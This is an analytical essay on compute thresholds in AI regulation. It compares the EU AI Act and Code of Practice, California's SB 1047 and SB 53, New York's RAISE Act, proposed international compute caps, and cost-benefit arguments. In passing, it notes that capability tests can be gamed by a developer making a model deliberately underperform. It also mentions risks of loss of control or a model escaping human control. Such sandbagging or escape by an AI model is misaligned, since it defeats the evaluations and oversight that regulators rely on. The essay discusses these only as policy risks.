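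Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that, if growth continues, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a model 1,000 times larger would exceed California's threshold several thousand times over. By then, many ordinary training runs would also exceed a threshold meant for a few of the world's largest.

The extra models could still be dangerous. If algorithms keep improving, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025. The share of models above the threshold that are dangerous could therefore rise even as more models cross it. It could also fall if software companies and hospitals learn to protect themselves against the attacks that such models make easier.

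### Other ways to choose which models to examine

Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would avoid relying on compute. Transformer objects that this would require thousands of expensive evaluations, mostly of models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and that only large companies could afford them. Capability tests also come after at least part of the training. They can miss abilities that a differently worded question would reveal, and a company could deliberately make its model perform badly.

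Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new method makes training six times as efficient, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold based on effective compute would become outdated more slowly, but regulators would have to agree on a measure of performance and wait for the results. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use but advise regulators against it for now.

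The number of users shows how many people a faulty model might affect, but nobody knows it before release. Development cost is known earlier. Casper and colleagues want a cost threshold in addition to the compute one, since a developer could keep compute low by paying people to write training data, or keep costs low by having machines generate it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes considering how far a system operates without human direction, which is more closely related to some of the feared harms but depends heavily on how people use the system.

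A law can also combine triggers. Some versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model that falls below its threshold. Both approaches could cover a model like o4-mini, but developers would be less certain whether the law applies to them.

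### Placing the threshold

The cost of catching a harmless model by mistake depends on the duties the threshold triggers. Suppose 200 harmless models cross it. If the only duty is to send a notice, at $20,000 per model, the total cost is $4 million. If developers have to wait for a license, at $50 million per model in delay and testing, the total is $10 billion. Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold.

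Their rule needs a qualification, which a cost-benefit test brings out. Let q be the probability that a model at a given level of compute is dangerous, c the cost of a duty and B the value of the harm that the duty would prevent if the model were dangerous. The duty is worth imposing when

q > c / B

Suppose, with invented figures, that a notice would prevent $20 million of harm from a dangerous model by alerting officials sooner. The notice is worth requiring when the chance that a training run produces such a model is above 1 in 1,000. If a license would prevent $5 billion of harm, it is worth requiring only when that chance is above 1 in 100. Larger runs are more likely to produce dangerous models, so the license should have the higher compute threshold. But if the license would prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is worth requiring when the chance is above 1 in 2,000, and its compute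 threshold should be lower than the one for the notice.

Heim and Koessler's rule therefore holds when the cost of a duty rises faster than the protection it gives. A supporter of the stringency reading can reply that catastrophes are the exception, because a grave enough harm justifies both stricter duties and a lower threshold. But nobody can estimate q well for a model that doesn't exist yet. Requiring a notice is fairly safe because little is lost if q turns out to be tiny, and the information can help officials estimate q for the next model. Heavier duties could start at a higher threshold or depend on test results.

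A legislature could therefore choose a low threshold with light duties or a high threshold with heavy ones, and call either precautionary. If it combined a low threshold with heavy duties, officials might be tempted to avoid applying the rule, as the EPA avoided listing hazardous air pollutants. A high threshold with light duties might achieve very little, since even models trained with enormous amounts of compute would only have to be reported.

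Heim and Koessler describe a threshold below the level of the most advanced models as a "margin of safety". They wrote that such a threshold would, at the time, have been 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and would have covered many models that later proved harmless. It offers the most protection against surprises, but it starts from only a judgment about which existing models seem safe.

Precaution doesn't determine whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. If regulators cover a group of models because nobody understands them, they should raise the threshold once experience shows that those models are safe. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make models of a given size more capable. But a lower threshold would cover small firms and universities, whose limited means were one reason for using compute as the trigger.

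Whether the threshold should rise or fall also depends on its purpose. To catch a dangerous capability when it first appears, regulators could raise the threshold as the largest models use more compute. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that capabilities found in the most advanced models are likely to be widely available within a year. A rising threshold would soon exempt later models with the same capabilities from scrutiny, even if they were just as dangerous.

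Governments also have economic reasons for preferring a particular threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that their models pose systemic risk.

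Whoever sets a compute threshold needs a legal way to change it. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds every three or six months. The AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold as technology changes. A threshold that only a legislature can change is riskier, as the EPA found with its thresholds for greenhouse gas permits.

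## What AI laws require above a compute threshold

AI laws in Europe and the United States use a compute threshold to decide which developers have extra duties, but use other means to decide how strict those duties are. Some researchers instead propose compute caps, where a single number determines both when the rule applies and how strict it is.

### The EU AI Act

The lower of the EU's two compute figures, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps identify general-purpose models. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a model trained with at least that much computation normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather would probably not count, even if its training used more computation.

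The act itself sets the higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, which helps identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as the risk of a major accident or of disruption to a critical sector. One legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have these capabilities.

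A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. With the notification, it can argue that its model should not count as posing systemic risk. If the company planning a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP wants to train a video generator, for example, it might point out that the model can't write software or answer chemistry questions. The model stays in the category unless the company persuades the Commission. When considering whether to designate a model below the threshold, the Commission looks at criteria that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the model's types of input and output.

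The presumption of systemic risk resembles the reversed burden of proof that Sachs defends, but a developer that fails to rebut the presumption faces much milder consequences. The FDA keeps an unproven drug off the market, while a company can still sell a model with systemic risk if it meets the additional duties.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. "Mitigate" and "adequate" don't specify how safe the model has to be. As Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), another article requires risk management measures to be "proportionate to the risks" and to reflect their severity and probability. The act therefore uses a compute threshold to decide when the duties apply and a proportionality test to decide how strict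 they are, much as Trouwborst and Preston would.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Precaution and proportionality in the Code of Practice

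Independent experts drafted the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show developers how they could meet the act's general duties. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it isn't conclusive evidence that they have complied.

The chapter's introductory recitals use precaution and proportionality for different purposes. Precaution matters particularly for systemic risks that scientists can't yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. When developers identify these risks, they should consider where research and adoption are heading. A company might therefore have to consider a danger that no existing model poses but the next one plausibly could. Proportionality governs the response, so the degree of scrutiny, and especially the level of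 detail in documents and reports, should match the size of the risk.

The recitals fit the trigger-only reading, in which precaution helps determine which dangers count and proportionality determines how much to do about them. The commitments that follow fit it less clearly.

A developer first lists the systemic risks its model could pose. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then tests the model, works out how harm might occur, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a range of numbers or a word such as "moderate", so a developer doesn't need a precise probability to comply.

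Next, the developer decides whether each risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of capability for each risk, at least one of which the model has not reached, and justifies using them. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until the risk becomes acceptable. The Code therefore comes close to a conditional ban, though developers write most of the conditions.

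They must also add a safety margin when they apply the tiers. Suppose a company's first tier covers models that help trained biologists make a dangerous virus, and its second covers models that help untrained people do so. The company has decided that second-tier models are unacceptable without strong safeguards. Tests place its new model slightly below that tier, but the testers had only two weeks, and similar tests have underestimated earlier models. The margin has to allow for such uncertainty, so the company may have to treat the model as if it had reached the second tier.

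Here precaution affects how strict the safeguards must be, although this part of the Code doesn't use the word. Two models with the same test results could need different safeguards because the company understands one of them less well. Under another recital, which has a similar effect, developers are expected to use at least the state of the art in managing risks, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. This is close to Stewart's best-available-technology version of the precautionary principle, which also excuses only those who can show that their activity is safe.

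However, the margin only has to be "appropriate", and the developer proposes both the margin and the tiers. A cautious company and a bold one could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions about releasing them. Both would have to explain their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so how strict the Code is will depend heavily on which explanations the office accepts.

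Other provisions reduce the burden where strictness would achieve little. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since stealing it would give a thief nothing new. Smaller companies may submit less detailed reports.

The experts who led the drafting chose these duties on the assumption that only 5 to 15 developers would be subject to the systemic risk obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested raising it, making the presumption easier to contest, or limiting enforcement to risks that only the most advanced models pose. If the Commission does none of this, duties that were proportionate for a few of the most capable models may become disproportionate for many of the others.

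### Reasonable care and self-written rules in American states

California's legislature has passed two bills that use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but impose very different duties above it. The first, SB 1047, would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. Pistillo and colleagues explain that a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the original.

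SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk that their models would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The phrase comes from negligence law, where American courts often apply it by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. This is roughly the cost-benefit formula without exact figures.

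This standard would have made strictness depend on the particular model. Suppose a test for hacking ability costs $2 million. Skipping the test would be careless if the model might plausibly help someone shut down a power grid. A reasonable developer might skip it for another model trained with the same amount of computation, if earlier tests showed that model could barely write a working program. Reasonable care can also become more demanding without a new law, because a safeguard that only one company uses today may be standard practice in two years.

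The drawback is that developers can't be sure what the law requires until a court decides, perhaps after the harm has happened. Courts would also need some idea of how likely an uncertain catastrophe was, which is the same problem cost-benefit analysis has. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that judges could use training compute as an indicator of whether harm was foreseeable. Compute could then affect how much care a developer owed, even under a law with no compute threshold.

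Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to large models regardless of their use. He was therefore criticizing both when the bill applied and how strictly it regulated.

A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but dropped the general duty of reasonable care. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish or follow its safety framework. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company assesses risks and decides on safeguards, but the act sets no maximum level of risk for a model. A company that promised not to release a model until outside experts had tested it for months would therefore face a stricter legal duty than a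 competitor that promised much less, because it would break the law if it released the model without that testing and the competitor would not.

New York made a similar change within a single act. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with legislative leaders. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops that ban and largely copies SB 53, including its threshold. However, it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days.

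Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Audits can make a company's promises more credible, but an auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework can't make a weak framework stricter. The baseline standards Newsom's office has recommended for California would go further, because the state would decide some of what a framework must achieve.

These bills are good evidence that a precautionary trigger doesn't settle how strict the rules must be. Legislators in California and New York removed the standard of reasonableness but kept roughly the same trigger, and experts' uncertainty about the danger did not prevent either version. Someone who thinks precaution also determines strictness could reply that this shows only what legislators did under pressure from industry, and that the weaker versions fall short of what precaution requires.

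### Letting capabilities or risk decide the safeguards

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to connect the trigger to the response without using compute for both. Compute remains only a first filter, as in Heim and Koessler's two-stage scheme, followed by two other kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, that triggers additional safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that people are willing to accept.

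Other industries already use risk thresholds. American aviation authorities accept a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. In Britain's nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death to a member of the public from any one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

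Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, because a limit on harm is what society cares about. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base these decisions on. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

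For example, suppose a government decides that a new model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by no more than 0.01 percentage points (the figures here are invented). If analysts think about ten groups a year might attempt one, the model may raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 0.001 percentage points. The analysts then work out which abilities would let a model give that much help, such as correcting mistakes in a laboratory procedure, and design a test for them. The test score becomes the capability threshold. A company can compare its model with that score without estimating the chance of an attack again.

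The arithmetic is easy, but each step depends on a guess. If 100 groups would make the attempt, the permitted help per group falls to a tenth, and a much less capable model might exceed it. Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates, so Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Even so, they think stating an acceptable level of risk in advance makes it harder for a company to wait until it has an expensive model to sell before deciding that a risk is acceptable.

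Someone also has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues break this choice into how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. Precaution bears most directly on uncertainty. For example, a regulator could compare the limit with the highest plausible estimate of risk instead of the middle one, which would make the safeguards stricter when the evidence was poor. The regulator would still need another reason to set the limit at 0.01 percentage points rather than 0.1.

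The Code of Practice adopts much of this design. Training compute brings a model under the systemic risk duties, capability tiers largely determine the safeguards, and developers may add risk estimates to the tiers. The Code's adoption of the design is not an independent endorsement, since Markus Anderljung co-wrote the 2024 paper and was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also defends leaving details to developers at first, on the grounds that regulators know too little to write specific rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate. It recommends that regulators replace some of the principles with rules as they learn more. The argument depends on close oversight, because the paper also accepts that developers' incentives don't match the public interest.

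Other tiered designs give officials more control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how duties attached to a compute threshold could grow as models become more dangerous. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government before a very large training run. Later, it would have to submit a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the run was acceptably safe. Eventually, it might need approval from regulators, who would have to be satisfied that the risk was low enough. Security requirements could rise in the same way, from describing the company's protections to meeting a standard that could stop foreign state spies.

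Belfield wants oversight to be proportionate to risk, yet the last stage of his proposal resembles the reversed burden of proof in the prohibitory version of precaution. A proportionate rule can be strict, because officials who believe the danger has become grave enough can regard a licensing requirement as proportionate. A developer might only have to file a form for a training run one year, but could be refused permission for a run of the same size in another year.

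### One number as both trigger and rule

In a tiered design, someone has to judge how dangerous a model is before deciding on the strictest measures. Supporters of compute caps think this judgment may come too late or be wrong, so they would set a compute limit in advance.

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted by the institute's researchers, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

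The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would face neither requirement. For further training of an existing model, the ban would begin at 10^23 FLOP. The company's planned run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP is 60 times the 10^24 FLOP limit, and GPT-4's training run was about 20 times that limit.

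Inspectors would enforce the cap by monitoring chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so at full speed they would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the chip limit would prevent forbidden runs much more effectively than small unreported ones.

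Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting such a low cap in advance. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and setting the cap too high could be far worse than setting it too low. Researchers also cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control how people run it, which would be much more intrusive than controlling training. The draft treaty assumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A developer under the EU's act can argue that its large model is harmless, but under the treaty that argument would not make a run above the cap lawful.

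These arguments for strictness rest on uncertainty and irreversibility, so they fit the stringency reading better than anything in current AI law does. They also depend on a premise about how much risk is tolerable. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that accepting such a risk would be wholly inconsistent with how society treats nuclear power and other dangers. The comparison is fair if the estimate is roughly right, since British nuclear regulators reject risks a thousand times smaller that threaten far fewer people. But the risk target comes from other fields, and someone who thought the probability of extinction was one in a million could accept the same target and see no need for the cap.

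Scher and colleagues call the treaty's thresholds guesses that need further study. They expect better algorithms to cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today could then be trained within the cap in two years, or sooner after a sudden discovery. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training. Its chief administrator could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

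The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher cap in *How to not build AGI*. He would limit the computation that goes into a model and its outputs to 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote. A second cap, of 10^20 operations per second, would limit how fast a model could run. This cap would also cover the extra computation after training that training thresholds miss. Developers would have to report computation above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 operations per second.

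Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments should prohibit from AI that they should manage. Prohibitions need crisp definitions, because countries that distrust each other must be able to check compliance, and they can count computing operations much more easily than they can agree on whether a foreign model is safe. He applies what he calls a precautionary principle to decide where to stop. Once a company has built a powerful system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and someone may steal it, so building the system and then testing it is a dangerous way to find out whether it is safe.

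Below the cap, Aguirre would regulate more dangerous systems more strictly. Licensing requirements would rise with capability, from simple notification to quantitative guarantees of safety before development. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that its system lacked one of these properties or was safe for some other reason. Aguirre considers even SB 1047 "quite low-touch", but most of his own system, unlike his cap, relies on evidence about particular models.

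The two caps differ by a factor of 1,000, although both proposals appeal to uncertainty and the danger of waiting. Their different aims explain much of the gap. Scher and colleagues want to prevent any large increase in AI capability, since models that can do AI research might quickly lead to superintelligence. Aguirre's cap is a backstop against superintelligence, and he relies on liability and licensing to control less extreme systems. Precaution can justify setting a cap well below the level suspected to be dangerous, but someone must first decide which danger to prevent and what other protections will be in place.

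Several other proposals combine an oversight threshold with a higher threshold for prohibition or central control. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Miotti and Wasil would reserve models above 10^24 FLOP for a multinational consortium. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same figure but bans runs above it. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would define their limits as "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk rather than as numbers, which requires the judgment that a cap is meant to avoid.

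A fixed compute limit is easy to check and leaves developers little room to argue, but it makes no exception for a model shown to be safe. If a company proved that its 10^25 FLOP model was harmless, the draft treaty would still forbid it until the parties changed the cap. Flexible standards can allow for such proof, but a developer or a sympathetic regulator can use the same flexibility to approve a dangerous model.

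The table compares the main regimes. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, developers largely write their own safety rules, so how strict these laws are depends mostly on those rules rather than on any of the usual legal standards.

| Regime | Compute line | What crossing it leads to | What sets strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test, mitigate and report | Proportionality, with a precautionary safety margin |
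| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency duties and, for large developers, a published framework | Mainly the developer's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 FLOP | Duties similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Mainly the developer's own framework |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and a cost above $100 million | A duty to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonableness, judged case by case |
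| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above the first line, a ban above the second | A fixed number, chosen on precautionary grounds |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP | Reporting above the first line, a ban above the second | A fixed number for the cap; capability and proof of safety below it |
| Bilge's proposal | 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Development only in a joint laboratory above the first line, a ban above the second | A fixed number, until adequate safeguards exist |

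## Whether the costs of compute-based training rules are justified

A compute cap would cost society far more than a duty to report large training runs, so a government choosing the cap needs reason to think the extra protection is worth the extra cost. International lawyers have tried to justify that cost by appealing to the right to life. Their critics answer that the benefits of AI are certain, while its worst dangers are speculative.

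### How much strictness the right to life requires

Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to regulate AI partly on the grounds that treaties on chemicals and biotechnology already extend precaution beyond the environment to human health. They compare today's uncertainty about AI with climate science in 1991, when small island states pressed for early action. An ambassador from Vanuatu said that those states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues think the alarm among AI experts meets the trigger in Rio Principle 15.

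This extension can be challenged. Druzin and colleagues note that Trouwborst limits precaution in general international law to the environment. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges also found, in a dispute over hormones in beef, that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation outside environmental law.

The right to life gives the argument firmer support because it binds every state. It requires governments to protect people from threats that private companies create, even though human rights law places no direct duties on the companies. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to particular people, a test that the risk of extinction from AI would probably fail. But the court has also required states to control dangerous activities, such as running a waste site near homes, before anyone is hurt. In 2019 the United Nations Human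 Rights Committee extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", whether or not anyone dies.

Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered the threat that rising seas would pose to islanders' lives in 10 to 15 years. The case supports their argument less than it seems to, since the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could make the same argument about an AI catastrophe it expected in the 2030s, provided it was using the time to protect people.

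The European court is more specific about strictness than Principle 15. It requires states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to make practical safety measures compulsory. A government that relied on voluntary promises from AI developers would struggle to meet that standard. However, the court lets each state choose suitable means, and it developed the standard for dangers that engineers understood. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), experts had warned officials about methane at a rubbish tip before it exploded. Officials could have required gas vents, but nobody knows an equivalent measure for a model that might escape human control.

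Druzin and colleagues make one much stricter suggestion, that governments should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their potential harms, including any threat of extinction. They reason that developers should have to prove their products are safe because developers hold most of the relevant information. But they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. Taken literally, the suggestion would be the kind of permanent ban Wiener warned about. It would also fail to address part of the danger that concerns Druzin and colleagues, because a developer could lose control of a model before offering it for sale.

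They also argue that the term "cost-effective" in Principle 15 does not require cost-benefit analysis. They are right about the term, but this rules out only one way of choosing the level of protection, and they don't offer another. They also rely on Sunstein, who they say asks only for the least costly means when a risk is catastrophic, but they leave out the limits he places on huge costs.

The legal argument therefore supports a compulsory minimum. States would have to assess the danger and supervise the companies creating it. They would probably also have to share what they learn, since the law of the sea tribunal has derived from "prudence and caution" a duty to exchange information about risks. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, so a state could accept their whole argument and still reject both licensing and a cap.

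### Certain benefits and speculative harms

The legal scholar John McGinnis opposes even minimal regulation for now. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that the risk of extinction is neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which lines of research create it, so they would hold back useful work without making anyone safer. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more, and subsidize research on AI that poses no such threat, which he argues would also teach people more about the dangers.

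His claim about probability challenges whether a precautionary duty applies at all, but it looked stronger in 2022 than it does now. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. These estimates are opinions, and people who study AI may be poor judges of how civilizations end, but they make it hard to treat the risk as too improbable to consider. The *AI Snake Oil* writers made a similar argument, that policymakers should ignore catastrophic risks because they are so uncertain. A reply in Lawfare pointed out that governments have a long history of regulating uncertain risks.

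McGinnis's other objections mostly concern strictness. A compute threshold covers every sufficiently large training run, so officials don't have to identify dangerous research, and light duties put little burden on harmless runs. His contrast between certain benefits and uncertain harms also needs adjusting. AI as a whole has large and well-documented benefits, but the only benefits lost to a rule are those of the models it stops, delays or makes more expensive. A duty to report a training run doesn't stop any models, and if regulators need more knowledge before acting firmly, it is one of the least burdensome ways to get it.

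Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin make a broader case against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments regulate a technology only if it could cause more than minor harms that market forces, lawsuits and existing laws won't control. They argue that precaution also causes harm. For example, they cite research suggesting that genetically modified crops could have prevented thousands of deaths from malnourishment in African countries that delayed approving the crops.

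Most of the policies they criticize are bans, requirements for prior approval, and rules they consider needlessly costly. One is San Francisco's permit scheme for delivery robots, which charged more than $1,400 for one robot and limited each permit to 180 days. They object to how strict these policies are, but accept that governments may regulate self-driving cars for safety.

Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power because a mistake there could be catastrophic, so their exception would also cover AI if it posed a comparable danger, such as extinction. They deny that it does, quoting a robotics executive who compared the chance of building a murderous AI to that of accidentally building a space station from Legos. That prediction was made in an argument about systems much less capable than those of 2026. If it is wrong, their principle gives little reason to oppose precautionary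 rules for the largest models, though they could still object to rules that cost more than necessary.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends regulating specific applications of large language models case by case, so a medical chatbot and a tool for writing advertisements would face different rules. This works for harms that arise from a particular use, but training rules exist largely because a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

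### What compliance and delay cost

The best-known official cost estimate comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which did not yet contain the compute threshold. The estimate therefore doesn't cover the duties that now apply above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Commission estimated that meeting the proposal's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants.

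Belfield expects complying with those duties to cost a company a small fraction of what it spends on development. Only a few companies can do the largest training runs, each does so once or twice a year, and they already assess risks while planning. He expects such runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions if past trends continue.

Rough arithmetic supports him on testing and paperwork. The company planning a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's A100 chips would need about 53 million chip-hours at full speed. If the chips run at 40 percent of that speed and each rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $265 million, and a $2 million program of safety tests would add less than 1 percent.

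Waiting for approval can cost much more. If its 30,000 chips stand idle while officials consider an application, the company loses $1.4 million a day, or $43 million a month. It could avoid most of this loss by applying early or using the chips for other work. But it might lose customers to a competitor that releases a model first, and that loss could exceed the rental bill.

Compliance will also take a larger share of the budget if computing gets cheaper and the threshold stays the same. A $2 million test would add less than 1% to the cost of a $265 million run, but it would equal a third of the $6 million in direct costs that DeepSeek reported for V3. Belfield assumes that governments will raise the threshold over time so that it still covers only the largest runs.

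Legal uncertainty is another burden on developers. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability left developers guessing how courts would treat them. An AI developer facing a general duty of reasonable care would have a similar problem, whereas one that only has to report training runs above a published compute threshold knows what to do. The comparison suggests that clear, light duties burden developers little, but it can't show how much AI research a stricter rule would discourage.

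Companies might also train their models somewhere else. The California Chamber of Commerce warned that SB 1047 would make AI business in the state too risky, and McGinnis fears that national rules would strengthen hostile countries. He thinks international rules would fail because no government could verify what research another was doing. A rule that would otherwise cut the risk by 20 percent would cut it by only 15 percent if a quarter of the dangerous runs moved abroad and stayed just as dangerous. The runs might even become more dangerous in a country with weaker security.

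How many companies would move depends on the rule. A company is unlikely to relocate a data center to avoid filing a form, but it might do so to escape a ban. A government can also make moving the training run less useful by attaching duties to selling a model, as the EU does. On verification, Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the international nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Governments could refuse chips to countries that don't regulate large training runs. This is a serious answer to McGinnis, but it needs cooperation among the countries that make the chips, and it would be less effective if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

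### What cutting the risk is worth

Jones asks how much a society should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, counting only people alive today. He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States gave up about 4 percent of its yearly output in response, mostly through reduced economic activity. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

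If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a rough lower estimate, Jones sets it at 0.01. He assumes a 1 percent risk and values a life at 180 years of average consumption. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.018, so society should spend just under 1.8 percent of its income.

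In Jones's fuller model, the risk is a single 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Even with spending this ineffective, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3 percent. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, with an initial risk between zero and 2 percent, the best level of spending averages over 8 percent of output, and most cases justify spending at least 1 percent.

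In his equations, the best amount to spend also depends heavily on the initial risk. Spending 15.8 percent of output would lower the risk from 1 percent to about 0.67 percent. If the initial risk were below roughly 0.24 percent and the other assumptions stayed the same, the best amount to spend would be nothing. Someone who shares McGinnis's view of the danger could therefore accept every other part of the model and reject its conclusion. Jones himself told Gilson (2026) in an interview that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

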